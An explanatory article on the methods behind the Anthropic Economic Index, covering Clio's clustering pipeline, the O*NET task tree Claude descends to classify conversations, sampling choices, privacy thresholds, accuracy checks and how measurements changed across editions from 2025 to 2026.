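# How the Anthropic Economic Index is built: Clio, O*NET task mapping and privacy safeguards

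## Clio, the tool behind the Index (December 2024)

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets in which Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, estimates what work people use Claude for. It began in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched about a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, to a US government list of work tasks and measured each task's and occupation's share of use. The paper also distinguished automation, where Claude does the task, from augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. The conversations came from a seven-day period (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). By June 2026, Anthropic had switched from one-week samples to sampling conversations every day (Anthropic, 2026).

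Economists studying AI and jobs had mostly relied on evidence such as forecasts of which tasks a language model could do, productivity experiments in single trades and surveys of workers. Handa and colleagues argue that none of these can track actual use as the models improve. Chat logs can track it, at least for one product, but only the AI companies hold them, and the companies have trouble using them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Clio*. Employees who read the chats would see users' personal and business secrets, as well as some distressing material. Published usage figures can help competitors. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

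Anthropic uses Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to get around these obstacles. Claude reads the conversations, and the researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them, with counts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for without showing anyone's searches. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company also uses it to look for misuse of Claude, which has affected how the tool describes what it finds.

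### O*NET, the list of tasks

The government list is O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0 has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, which are short descriptions of job duties. The statements cover the 923 occupations on which O*NET collects data, with an average of about twenty tasks each. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance to the occupation and averages at least 3.0 on importance, and "supplemental" otherwise. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each task belongs to exactly one occupation, which makes the list convenient for counting. Matching a conversation to a task therefore also matches it to an occupation, such as Computer Network Architects, and to one of 22 major groups, in this case Computer and Mathematical Occupations. The user may not hold that job. As Handa and colleagues point out, some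 questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals.

### One conversation through the pipeline

Clio finds groups in whatever conversations it receives, without a built-in list of tasks or topics. The steps are easiest to follow with an example. Tamkin and colleagues give several from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's GPT models. In one, a user sends a one-line message, with "social" misspelled, asking for a caption for a social media video about why local small businesses should use video marketing.

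Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or the user's request. Ordinary code can count the turns. To identify the request, Clio gives the whole transcript to Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, with the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The prompt limits the answer to two sentences, requires English whatever the language of the chat, and forbids proper nouns, including names. It also supplies the opening words of the answer so the summaries share one form. In the WildChat example, the summary describes a request for a caption for a reel about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.

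The user had written *video* marketing. The slip does no harm here, but the later steps work from the summary, not the transcript, so they can't recover anything the summary loses. A badly phrased question can also cause errors. In a post about opening the tool to outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) warned that such a question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats.

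Next, a program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Clio's case) that represents the meaning of a text. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so a computer can measure the distance between any two summaries. The embedding model has been trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A summary about video captions should land near one about photo captions, even if the two share few words, and far from one about tax returns. Because all the summaries are in English, the summary of a request in Japanese can land next to that of the same request in Spanish.

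Clio then uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the points into clusters of conversations whose summaries have similar meanings. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the computer places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres.

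In Anthropic's runs, the number of clusters, k, can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could go on before it formed its own cluster. Anthropic's announcement described Clio's steps as "powered entirely by Claude", which is slightly imprecise because the embeddings come from a publicly available model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and k-means doesn't use a language model.

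K-means always returns k clusters, whether or not the data have natural divisions. Tamkin and colleagues think that conversations mostly lack such divisions, and describe a continuous spread of conversation types in which k-means picks out neighbourhoods. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns outside researchers that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that a difference in size between two clusters may be noise. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations spanned several topics. For measuring how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, with the clusters as a guide to what each category contains. The Index measures how common things are, which is a good reason for it to use O*NET's fixed list.

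Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to its centre, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries provide contrast, without which a dozen neighbouring clusters might all be named "write social media posts". Sonnet named the cluster containing the caption request "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

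Thousands of such names are still too many to look through, so Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from the bottom up. To make each new level, it does the following:

1. It embeds the name and description of every cluster and uses k-means again, this time to sort the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. A full list might not fit into the amount of text that Claude can take in at once.
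2. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters across the border, so that a theme lying on the boundary is neither missed nor counted twice.
3. Claude merges duplicates among the proposals from all the neighbourhoods.
4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best. The categories appear in random order, because a model may favour items by their place in a list.
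5. Claude renames each category to match the clusters that actually ended up in it.

The target number of clusters shrinks by a constant factor from each level to the one above. With L levels, the factor is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)), where n_base and n_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and the top. For three levels with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is the square root of 1/100, or one tenth, so the target for the middle level is 100. Claude may depart from each target by up to half. Tamkin and colleagues also tried two conventional algorithms for building hierarchies and found that they gave worse results. The Index uses the same approach as Clio to arrange O*NET's statements into the task hierarchy that Claude descends when it classifies a conversation.

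The caption cluster falls under "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", which in turn falls under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". These labels are informative, but others are much less so. Two more of the WildChat examples, a question about metaphysics and one about graphics-card use when training a language model, are grouped together at the top level under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which could cover nearly anything people do with a chatbot.

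Anthropic acknowledges that a label can also sound more severe than the typical conversation under it, because the hierarchy prompts include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The preference is there because Clio is also used for safety monitoring.

To protect privacy, Clio prompts Claude to leave private details out of summaries and cluster names, drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and has Claude check the finished descriptions before any analyst sees them.

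### Which conversations enter, and what a run costs

A cluster's percentage depends on how the conversations were sampled. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods. The simpler one draws conversations at random, so the number of replies doesn't affect a conversation's chance of being included. The other draws Claude's replies at random, then keeps only the latest drawn reply from each conversation, together with the transcript up to that point. Each conversation appears at most once, but those with more replies are more likely to be included.

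If Clio samples one reply in every hundred, a conversation with a single reply has a 1% chance of entering the sample. A conversation with twenty replies is left out only if Clio samples none of them, so its chance of entering is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At lower sampling rates, the ratio between the two chances approaches twenty to one.

Sampling conversations gives the share of chats that concern a topic, while sampling replies comes closer to giving the share of Claude's activity. If programmers tend to have longer chats than people who want recipes, programming will have a larger share when replies are sampled. Tamkin and colleagues sampled one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024 for their general picture of use on Claude.ai. They sampled replies for their comparison of languages, which left 2,281,911 conversations, so percentages from the two runs are not strictly comparable.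 Both runs covered only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and excluded business customers.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Of this, $45.00 is for Haiku to read the transcripts and write the summaries, $3.75 is for naming the clusters, and $0.06 is for the hierarchy. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure and price text) and that each gets one 100-token summary. Longer conversations would raise the cost roughly in proportion, as would further open-ended questions if each required a separate reading of the transcript. At these rates, a million conversations would cost around $500, which is cheap enough to repeat the analysis regularly, as the Index does.

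### How accurate the results are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by checking the output of each step by hand and by running the whole pipeline on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew.

To test Clio's summaries, reviewers read 200 Claude.ai conversations and judged whether each summary reflected the exchange. Half of the conversations were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The reviewers found 96% of the summaries accurate overall. The figure was 93% for the random half, which is more relevant to the Index because the Index deals mainly with ordinary conversations. With only 100 conversations in that half, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between roughly 86% and 97%. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but tended to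 keep any harmful one.

In a much larger check on clusters, reviewers went through 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these were still close to the cluster's topic, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about analysing business case studies. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 95% of the higher-level categories built on such conversations.

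Checking summarising and clustering separately does not show how their errors combine. If the errors were independent, both steps would be correct for about nine in ten ordinary conversations. But the errors may well be correlated, since a conversation that is hard to summarise is probably also hard to cluster. Anthropic used artificial conversations to test the steps together and find out how the errors combine.

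To make them, the researchers wrote down 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and investment. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse requests split each topic into narrower ones. Claude then wrote opening messages for these, varying the length, tone and language at random, and carried on each conversation as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 chats, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the topics. It then received the list of 20 and assigned each whole cluster to the topic that fitted best. A chat could therefore end up under the wrong topic if Clio placed it in a cluster about something else or matched its cluster to the wrong topic.

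Clio put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a companion set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics. The researchers attributed this largely to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the chats, and partly to overlap between categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

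In this test, Clio had the correct list of topics to choose from. The researchers also let it build its own top-level categories and judged these by eye. Most were sensible, but some were odd. For example, many of the chats about geopolitics went into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

The 94% is good evidence that Clio works on clean input, but it is harder to say how far the result carries over to real chats. Nobody knows the true distribution of topics in real chats, so Clio can't be scored against it. Claude also wrote the artificial chats, each from a single narrow topic, and then summarised them and sorted the clusters. Real users drop words, paste in half a document and change the subject. In the manual review, most summary errors came from conversations on several topics, which this way of generating chats would rarely produce.

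Nearly all of these tests concerned the topic of a conversation, but one concerned harm. Claude rated the harmfulness of the 200 conversations from the summary check from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human reviewers' ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Anthropic now cautions that its 2024 accuracy figures apply to facets about a conversation's *topic*, and tells researchers not to cite them for facets that judge how Claude behaved or how a user felt. The Index's division into automation and augmentation needs separate evidence because it concerns how the user and model work together rather than the topic. The matching to O*NET also needs separate evidence, because choosing among nearly 20,000 task statements, many of them similar in meaning, is far harder than choosing among 20 broad subjects.

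## Sorting a million conversations into O*NET tasks (February 2025)

Handa and colleagues could not simply show Claude each conversation with the whole O*NET list and ask which task fits best, because the list exceeds Claude's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. If a task statement averages about 20 tokens, the list comes to roughly 400,000 tokens. Even a model with a large enough context window would have to process the whole list again for each of the million conversations.

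The researchers arranged the tasks in a tree instead. Claude first chooses a broad category, then a narrower one within it, and then a task.

### The task tree

Handa and colleagues built the tree by applying Clio's method for arranging clusters to the O*NET task statements. The tree has 12 categories at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom, slightly more than the 18,838 in O*NET release 31.0. Clio's rule that levels shrink by a constant factor sets a target of √(12 × 19,530), or about 484, for the middle level, 2% above the actual number.

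On average, a top category contains 474/12 ≈ 40 middle categories, and a middle category contains 19,530/474 ≈ 41 tasks. Going from the top of the tree to a single task therefore means comparing about 12 + 40 + 41 = 93 options instead of 19,530. Spacing the levels evenly keeps this number low. With only 100 middle categories, the average would be 12 + 8 + 195 = 215. Individual branches can be much larger or smaller than average. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) used a similar tree with 400 middle categories, which held between 12 and 142 tasks each.

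Stein used the same 12 top categories as Anthropic to sort the software tools that AI agents work with. Most of the categories cover subjects such as healthcare, energy or transport. Handa and colleagues found about 20% of conversations in "Create and preserve art, culture, and religious artifacts", a larger share than the category's name might suggest.

These categories are separate from O*NET's major occupational groups. Claude uses the tree only to find a task, and the task's occupation then determines the major group. Nearly half of the conversations went down the information technology branch, but 37.2% fell under Computer and Mathematical Occupations, presumably because many occupations outside that group also have computing tasks.

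### One conversation's descent

Suppose a user asks Claude to fix a Python script that stops with an error. Claude 3.5 Haiku first screens the conversation by answering yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes this test easy to pass, so a student's conversation about debugging a hobby project would probably pass as easily as a professional programmer's.

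Claude next receives the 12 top categories and is asked to identify the task that the assistant performs in the conversation. It can reason for up to four sentences, then must copy one option exactly. The script would presumably go under information technology. Claude then chooses among the categories in that branch, one of which covers programming and debugging, and finally among the tasks in the chosen category. A likely result is the task of modifying software to correct errors. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, with 6% of use.

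Because the instruction concerns the assistant's task, a pupil who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis may add to the count for teachers. *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant, classifies the user's goal and the AI's action separately, which would distinguish the pupil's learning from the AI's teaching.

The prompt has no "none of these" option, so every conversation that passes the screen and reaches the bottom of the tree gets a task, even if O*NET has no good match. Claude also can't go back up the tree, so if it picks the wrong category at the top, the right task never appears among its options.

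*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. It embeds a summary of each chat and finds the three O*NET tasks with the nearest embeddings. Because it searches all the tasks at once, no early choice can rule out the right one. However, the match then depends on the quality of the summary and on text similarity, and no model weighs the options against the conversation. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, but the results were similar, so they kept the simpler one-task version.

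"Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?" is inconsistent about what Claude reads as it descends the task hierarchy. One passage describes mapping "summarized, privacy-preserved" conversations to tasks, which suggests short summaries like those Clio uses for clustering. But the published prompts introduce the text as a conversation between Claude and a user, and contain a slot labelled "conversation". The paper also contrasts this analysis of individual conversations with one based on clusters. Claude most likely reads the full transcript, which would help with long chats, since Clio's summaries sometimes leave out some of a user's requests.

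### Work and non-work conversations

The screen checks for occupational tasks, whether or not the user is at work. Anthropic (2025) noted when it launched the Index that someone asking for writing advice could be working or writing a novel as a hobby.

To measure how much non-work use remained after screening, Handa and colleagues had Clio label each conversation as explicitly work, likely work, possibly work or non-work, with similar scales for coursework and personal use. Clio labeled 23% of the conversations non-work. Coursework made up 5–10%, depending on how confident a label they required. The remaining 77% includes conversations that were only "possibly" work, so it is not all professional use.

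Most of the non-work conversations still matched a sensible task. For example, Clio matched conversations about planning a holiday to a task for travel agents. The match doesn't reflect how difficult the request is. Handa and colleagues note that instructions for a basic omelette don't indicate culinary expertise, although such a request can count towards a cook's tasks.

### From tasks to occupations

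After the descent, Clio has a count of conversations for each task, and Handa and colleagues add these up by occupation. O*NET lists each task statement under a single occupation, but they treat some tasks as belonging to several, probably because the same wording appears under more than one. They divide the conversations for such a task equally among its occupations, so if three occupations share a task with 900 conversations, each receives 300.

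The equal split prevents double counting, but it doesn't account for how many people work in each occupation or how much of their time the task takes. A small occupation therefore gets the same share as a large one.

Users who open many short chats could also distort the results. A programmer might start a new conversation for every bug, while a lawyer works through a whole contract in one. Handa and colleagues checked this by counting unique accounts for each task instead of conversations, and the shares of the occupational groups hardly changed.

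Before publishing, Anthropic drops every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. This threshold protects privacy and removes some statistical noise, but it also means readers can't tell a rarely used task from one that nobody used.

This affects the figures for how deeply AI has spread within occupations. Handa and colleagues found that AI was used for at least a quarter of tasks in about 36% of occupations, at least half in 11% and at least three-quarters in 4%. A task counts as used only if it passed the threshold. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks with 14 conversations each. None of the tasks counts as used, despite the total of 280 conversations. Another occupation with 20 tasks could reach the quarter mark with only 75 conversations, if they were split evenly among five tasks and each task's conversations came from enough accounts.

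The minimum is a fixed number of conversations, so its effect depends on sample size. Fifteen conversations are 0.015% of a sample of 100,000 but 0.0015% of a million. A larger sample will therefore show more tasks in use even if behaviour hasn't changed.

Appel and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how much AI could raise US productivity growth. In their sample of a million conversations, the estimate was 1.8 percentage points a year when they counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations. Including every task with at least 15 raised it to about 5 points. They chose the 200-conversation cut-off because it reproduced their earlier result from a sample of 100,000.

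### The five interaction patterns

Claude uses a separate prompt to classify conversations as automation or augmentation, choosing the pattern that best describes how the user works with it in each conversation. Anthropic published the shares below with the first edition.

| Pattern | Class | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | 27.8% | The user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, with little further discussion |
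| Feedback loop | Automation | 14.8% | Claude does the task while the user mainly reports results, such as new error messages |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | 31.3% | The user refines Claude's work over several turns |
| Learning | Augmentation | 23.3% | The user wants an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | 2.8% | The user asks Claude to check the user's own work |

If a conversation contains several patterns, Claude picks the most frequent. It can also answer "None", which the prompt encourages it to do liberally. The published shares add up to 100%, so they evidently exclude the "None" answers. Appel and colleagues later gave the early 2025 figures as 56% augmentation and 41% automation, which leaves about 3% without a pattern.

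The headline result of 57% augmentation depends heavily on how feedback loops are classified. Nearly all of them involve coding, with the user running the program and passing errors back to Claude. Handa and colleagues call this automation because the user contributes little beyond those reports, but one could also see it as the user and Claude solving a problem together. Counting feedback loops as augmentation would raise augmentation to 72% and cut automation to 28%.

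The data also leave out what users do after the chat. If a user has Claude write a memo and then rewrites it by hand, the conversation counts as automation because the editing takes place outside it. Handa and colleagues suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher for this reason. But a user who spends several turns improving a report with Claude may still be replacing work that a colleague used to do.

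### Checks by human reviewers

Anthropic's privacy policy lets its researchers read conversations on which users have submitted feedback. Handa and colleagues checked 150 of these by hand and judged Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of them at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the bottom.

The decline in accuracy is about what one would expect from three choices in a row. Assuming an acceptable task always lies under acceptable categories, Claude got the first choice right 95.3% of the time, the second 95.8% of the time when the first was right, and the third 94.2% of the time when the first two were right. Each choice adds an error in about one of every twenty cases that were correct until then.

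With 150 conversations, the sampling error on the 86% is about ±6 percentage points. The sample may also be biased, because people who press a feedback button could be unusually pleased or annoyed, or have unusual requests. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these chats probably differ from ordinary ones, but consider them more reliable than the available public datasets.

"Acceptable" is also a lenient standard, because several tasks may suit a conversation and Claude gets credit for any of them. The reviewers applied a stricter standard to the interaction patterns and found that Claude had chosen the best label in 90.7% of cases, though it had only five to choose from.

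The reviewers of the task assignments saw Claude's choices before judging them, which may have made them more likely to agree. Stein ran a blind test instead. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted agent tools, or the servers that bundle them, into the 12 top-level categories without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 74% of the tools and 78% of the servers, while the Index's reviewers agreed with 95.3% of its assignments at the same level. A software tool may be harder to place than a conversation, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Index's figures would be lower in a blind test. At lower levels of Stein's category tree, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same answer less than 70% of the time.

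People also disagree with each other. For *Working with AI*, three authors independently matched 100 Copilot conversations to O*NET work activities, which are broader than tasks. Agreement between pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful readers differ this much over broad activities, a conversation will often have no single correct task. Handa and colleagues therefore had good reason to accept any reasonable answer, but this means the 86% is not the chance that a human would pick the same task.

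The remaining 14% makes the figures on depth of use less certain. If all of the million conversations were sorted through the tree, about 140,000 would be assigned to an unacceptable task, and 15 of them from five accounts are enough to make an unused task look used. The threshold also excludes some real use, so the true share of occupations could be above or below 36%.

### A second route to the same totals

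Handa and colleagues also repeated the analysis with Clio's clusters. Clio grouped about 2.8 million conversations from 28 November to 18 December 2024 by the user's request. Claude then sent each whole cluster down the tree to a single task. The researchers tried several cluster sizes and compared the results with those from individual conversations. These are the lowest correlations they found at any size:

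| Level | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational groups | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Pearson's correlation compares the shares themselves, so a few very common tasks can dominate it, while Spearman's compares only the rankings. The lower Spearman figure at the task level suggests that the two methods agree somewhat on the most common tasks but very little on the order of the rest.

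The decline is partly because O*NET contains many near-duplicate tasks. Handa and colleagues give the example of "diagnose, troubleshoot, and resolve hardware, software, or other network system problems" and "perform initial debugging procedures". If the first method put a thousand conversations about crashed systems under one of these tasks and the second method put them all under the other, the task counts would differ completely. But if both tasks belong to computing occupations, the total for that group would be the same.

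Clustering also loses detail. At one of the sizes tested, a cluster held about 1,500 conversations, which all had to be assigned to the same task. A rare task that would have passed the threshold on its own could therefore be counted under a neighbouring one. Direct assignment avoids this problem, but it still found fewer than 20% of O*NET's tasks in use.

The two samples differed in ways that probably lowered the correlations. The cluster sample covered three weeks instead of one, left out conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as harmful, and had no screen for occupational content. But the correlations may also be too high, because both methods rely on Claude and the same tree. If Claude tends to put a certain kind of request under the wrong occupation, it will probably do so in both. The 0.95 correlation is strong evidence that the occupational groups' shares don't depend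 on whether Claude classifies conversations or clusters, but it doesn't rule out errors common to both methods.

Microsoft and OpenAI used broader categories in their own studies. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), both companies had a model match each conversation to one of O*NET's Intermediate Work Activities, which group similar tasks. With these categories, the model has to choose between near-duplicate tasks less often, but the results lose task-level detail and a further step is needed to connect the activities to occupations.

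## Changes to the measurements, and what chats leave out (2025 to 2026)

Anthropic published five more editions of the Index between March 2025 and June 2026. In mid-November 2026, it still listed the Index as last updated on 26 June.

| Published | Claude.ai sample | Main changes in method |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Categories built from the conversations; no screen for occupational content |
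| 15 September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Business transcripts; countries and US states |
| 15 January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Nine new estimates, including task success |
| 24 March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Comparison of new and experienced users |
| June 2026 | Continuous | Classification of outputs; a survey linked to usage |

The samples in the first four of these editions each held about a million Claude.ai conversations.

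Matching conversations to O*NET tasks can't reveal uses that have no O*NET task, so in March 2025 Anthropic (2025) released a second classification of the same conversations, with 630 categories that Clio built from users' requests. The categories include choosing fonts and handling time zones in code. The two classifications can also be compared. For example, some conversations are classified in O*NET under "fine artists, including painters, sculptors, and illustrators", but Anthropic thinks most of them concern digital art.

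The same edition dropped the screen for occupational content and excluded only conversations that safety classifiers had flagged. Anthropic found that this made little difference to the results. That is plausible, since nearly a quarter of the conversations that passed the original screen were not work. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) lists a "none" value for conversations with no task selected, an answer that the original prompts did not allow.

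### Business transcripts

Companies build Claude into their own software through its API, a connection between programs. For the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues sampled a million API records from customers who sent about half of the traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. Each record is one prompt with Claude's response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, and the data doesn't link it to earlier requests.

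Anthropic classified 77% of the API records as automation and 12% as augmentation, while Claude.ai conversations were split almost evenly between the two. Much of this difference is probably real, because a program that sends Claude an invoice and stores the answer leaves little room for collaboration. But task iteration, which counts as augmentation, takes place over several turns, so a single exchange may not show it.

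The privacy threshold exaggerates another of their comparisons, in which automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of API tasks. When a pattern had too few records to publish, they counted it as zero. Suppose a task has 16 directive records, 14 of task iteration and 13 of learning. Augmentation has more records than automation, 27 to 16, but both of its patterns fall below the 15-record minimum, so the task counts as dominated by automation.

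### Countries and states

Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Clio did not support analysis by geography, but the September 2025 edition covered more than 150 countries and every US state. Appel and colleagues took these locations from IP addresses, which identify internet connections, rather than having Claude infer them from the chats. They published only totals and left out connections through VPNs and hosting services, which can hide where a user is.

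To compare places of different sizes, they introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = share of Claude use / share of population aged 15 to 64

The US had 21.6% of global use and an AUI of 3.62, which implies about 6% of the world's working-age population. State AUIs are based on shares of US use and working-age population, so the 3.82 for Washington, DC is on a different scale. On the global scale, it would be about 3.82 × 3.62, or nearly 14. The AUI also counts conversations where users connect, not where they live, so commuters who use Claude in Washington add to the city's use but not to its population.

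The minimum of 15 conversations and five accounts applies to each combination of country and task. Categories built from requests need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. For most comparisons, Appel and colleagues also require at least 200 conversations per country or 100 per state. Sampling error alone is about ±14% of measured use with 200 conversations and about ±20% with 100. The true error is larger if a few people account for many of the conversations.

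In a country with 200 conversations, a task appears only if it makes up at least 7.5% of use, compared with 0.0015% in the global sample. Published task lists for small countries therefore lean towards the most common tasks, many of which involve coding. This higher threshold can't explain why coding made up over half of India's use, because India supplied about 7% of all conversations.

Abuse can distort the figures for small places too. Utah had the second-highest AUI among the states in August 2025, but a notable part of its traffic looked like coordinated abuse. Appel and colleagues kept Utah after checks suggested this traffic did not drive the results. In the January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues excluded Wyoming and the Seychelles because abuse made up a large fraction of their traffic.

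### Claude's estimates of difficulty and success

Two debugging conversations can fall under the same O*NET task even if Claude is asked to fix one line in the first and reorganise a whole program in the second. Appel and colleagues added nine measures in January 2026 to capture such differences. Claude estimates all nine by answering questions about each transcript.

| Measure | Average on Claude.ai, November 2025 |
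|---|---|
| Time a competent professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| Time needed with AI | 15.4 minutes |
| Conversations with more than one task | 9% |
| User could have done the task alone | 88% |
| Education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years |
| Education needed to understand the response | 12.2 years |
| Purpose | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal |
| Claude's freedom to make decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
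| Task completed successfully | 67% |

To test new classifiers on Claude.ai, the researchers compared Claude's answers with a human's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They revised or discarded classifiers that did badly. Claude's answers to a simple question about success agreed better with human ratings than its answers to a complex one. Asking Claude to reason before answering substantially improved the two time estimates and the autonomy rating, so the researchers kept that step only for those three measurements.

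Anthropic aimed for what it calls directional accuracy, meaning that a group of tasks with a higher score should have more of the quality being measured, even if the score itself is off. It doesn't give an accuracy rate for each measure. Two kinds of estimate have some outside support. Claude's time estimates correlate with the time people spent on software tasks, and its estimates of the education behind prompts rise with the share of an occupation's workers who have a degree.

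Success is harder to check because Claude is judging Claude's work, usually without seeing what happened next. A user who leaves with faulty code may look the same as one who leaves satisfied. In the API data, estimated success does fall with task length, as expected, from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for those of five hours or more. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also finds lower success on longer tasks in controlled tests. But METR assigns the tasks, while Claude's users choose which ones to bring, so the 67% is a success rate for the requests people make, not for work in general.

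When Appel and colleagues multiplied each task's time savings by its estimated success rate, their estimate of AI's effect on annual US productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data.

### Comparing one edition with another

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the classifying model. It replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, saying the newer model was more accurate on internal benchmarks. The September edition used Sonnet 4, and the January edition used Sonnet 4.5.

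Appel and colleagues tested the effect of one such change by running Sonnet 3.7 on the August 2025 conversations. It classified 45% as automation, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4. Both figures were above the early-2025 level of 41%, so the new model does not fully explain the increase. But it probably does explain why the September edition found automation ahead of augmentation for the first time. Sonnet 4 classified about 4% of the August conversations as neither. If the share was similar with Sonnet 3.7, augmentation would still have led by about 51% to 45%.

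In November 2025, with Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier, automation was back at 45% and augmentation at 52%. Appel and colleagues treat the August figure as a temporary spike and suggest that new product features encouraged collaboration. They note that changing models usually has modest effects. Still, the four-point fall in automation is the same size as the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 on identical conversations. Without a similar test for Sonnet 4.5, the fall is weak evidence that people changed how they worked.

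The mix of users also changes. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, partly because some students were on holiday and partly because more casual users had signed up. People who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users did. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task and 4 after further controls for model, purpose and country. With a 5-point gap, average success would fall by one point if the experienced group's share of conversations fell by 20 percentage points, even if Claude and every user performed as before.

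A single week can also be unusual. Daily samples in the June 2026 edition showed that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

The widely quoted share of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks changes definition between editions. The first Index put it at 36%. The January 2026 figure of 49% combines all the samples up to then, so a task counts if it passed the usage threshold in any of them. This cumulative figure can't fall, and it keeps every false match from earlier editions. Part of the rise from 36% to 49% comes from looking at more conversations.

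### How agents change what is counted

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can take many steps to carry out one instruction. If a developer asks it to add a login page, it might make 40 API calls to read files, write code and fix errors. The API data could then contain 40 records spread over several O*NET tasks, while the same request in a Claude.ai chat would be one conversation with one task.

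Anthropic says this splitting helps explain why the API's ten most common tasks did not take a much larger share of traffic in February 2026, even though coding grew. The splitting also makes coding's share of API records a poor guide to the number of projects. Over the same period, coding moved from Claude.ai to the API, so a fall in coding on Claude.ai does not mean people used Claude less for programming.

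Another option is to count whole sessions. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic assigned each interactive session to the one of nine kinds of work that best described its aim. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in automatically recorded data. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's agreement with Claude, because the recorded changes don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcript. The drawback is that a session that includes planning, coding and testing gets only one label.

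The number of turns has also become a weaker measure of the amount of work. In June 2026, Anthropic found a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth when people produced a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, another of its agent products. The median Claude Code session that produced the same kind of output had one human prompt.

### What the transcripts leave out

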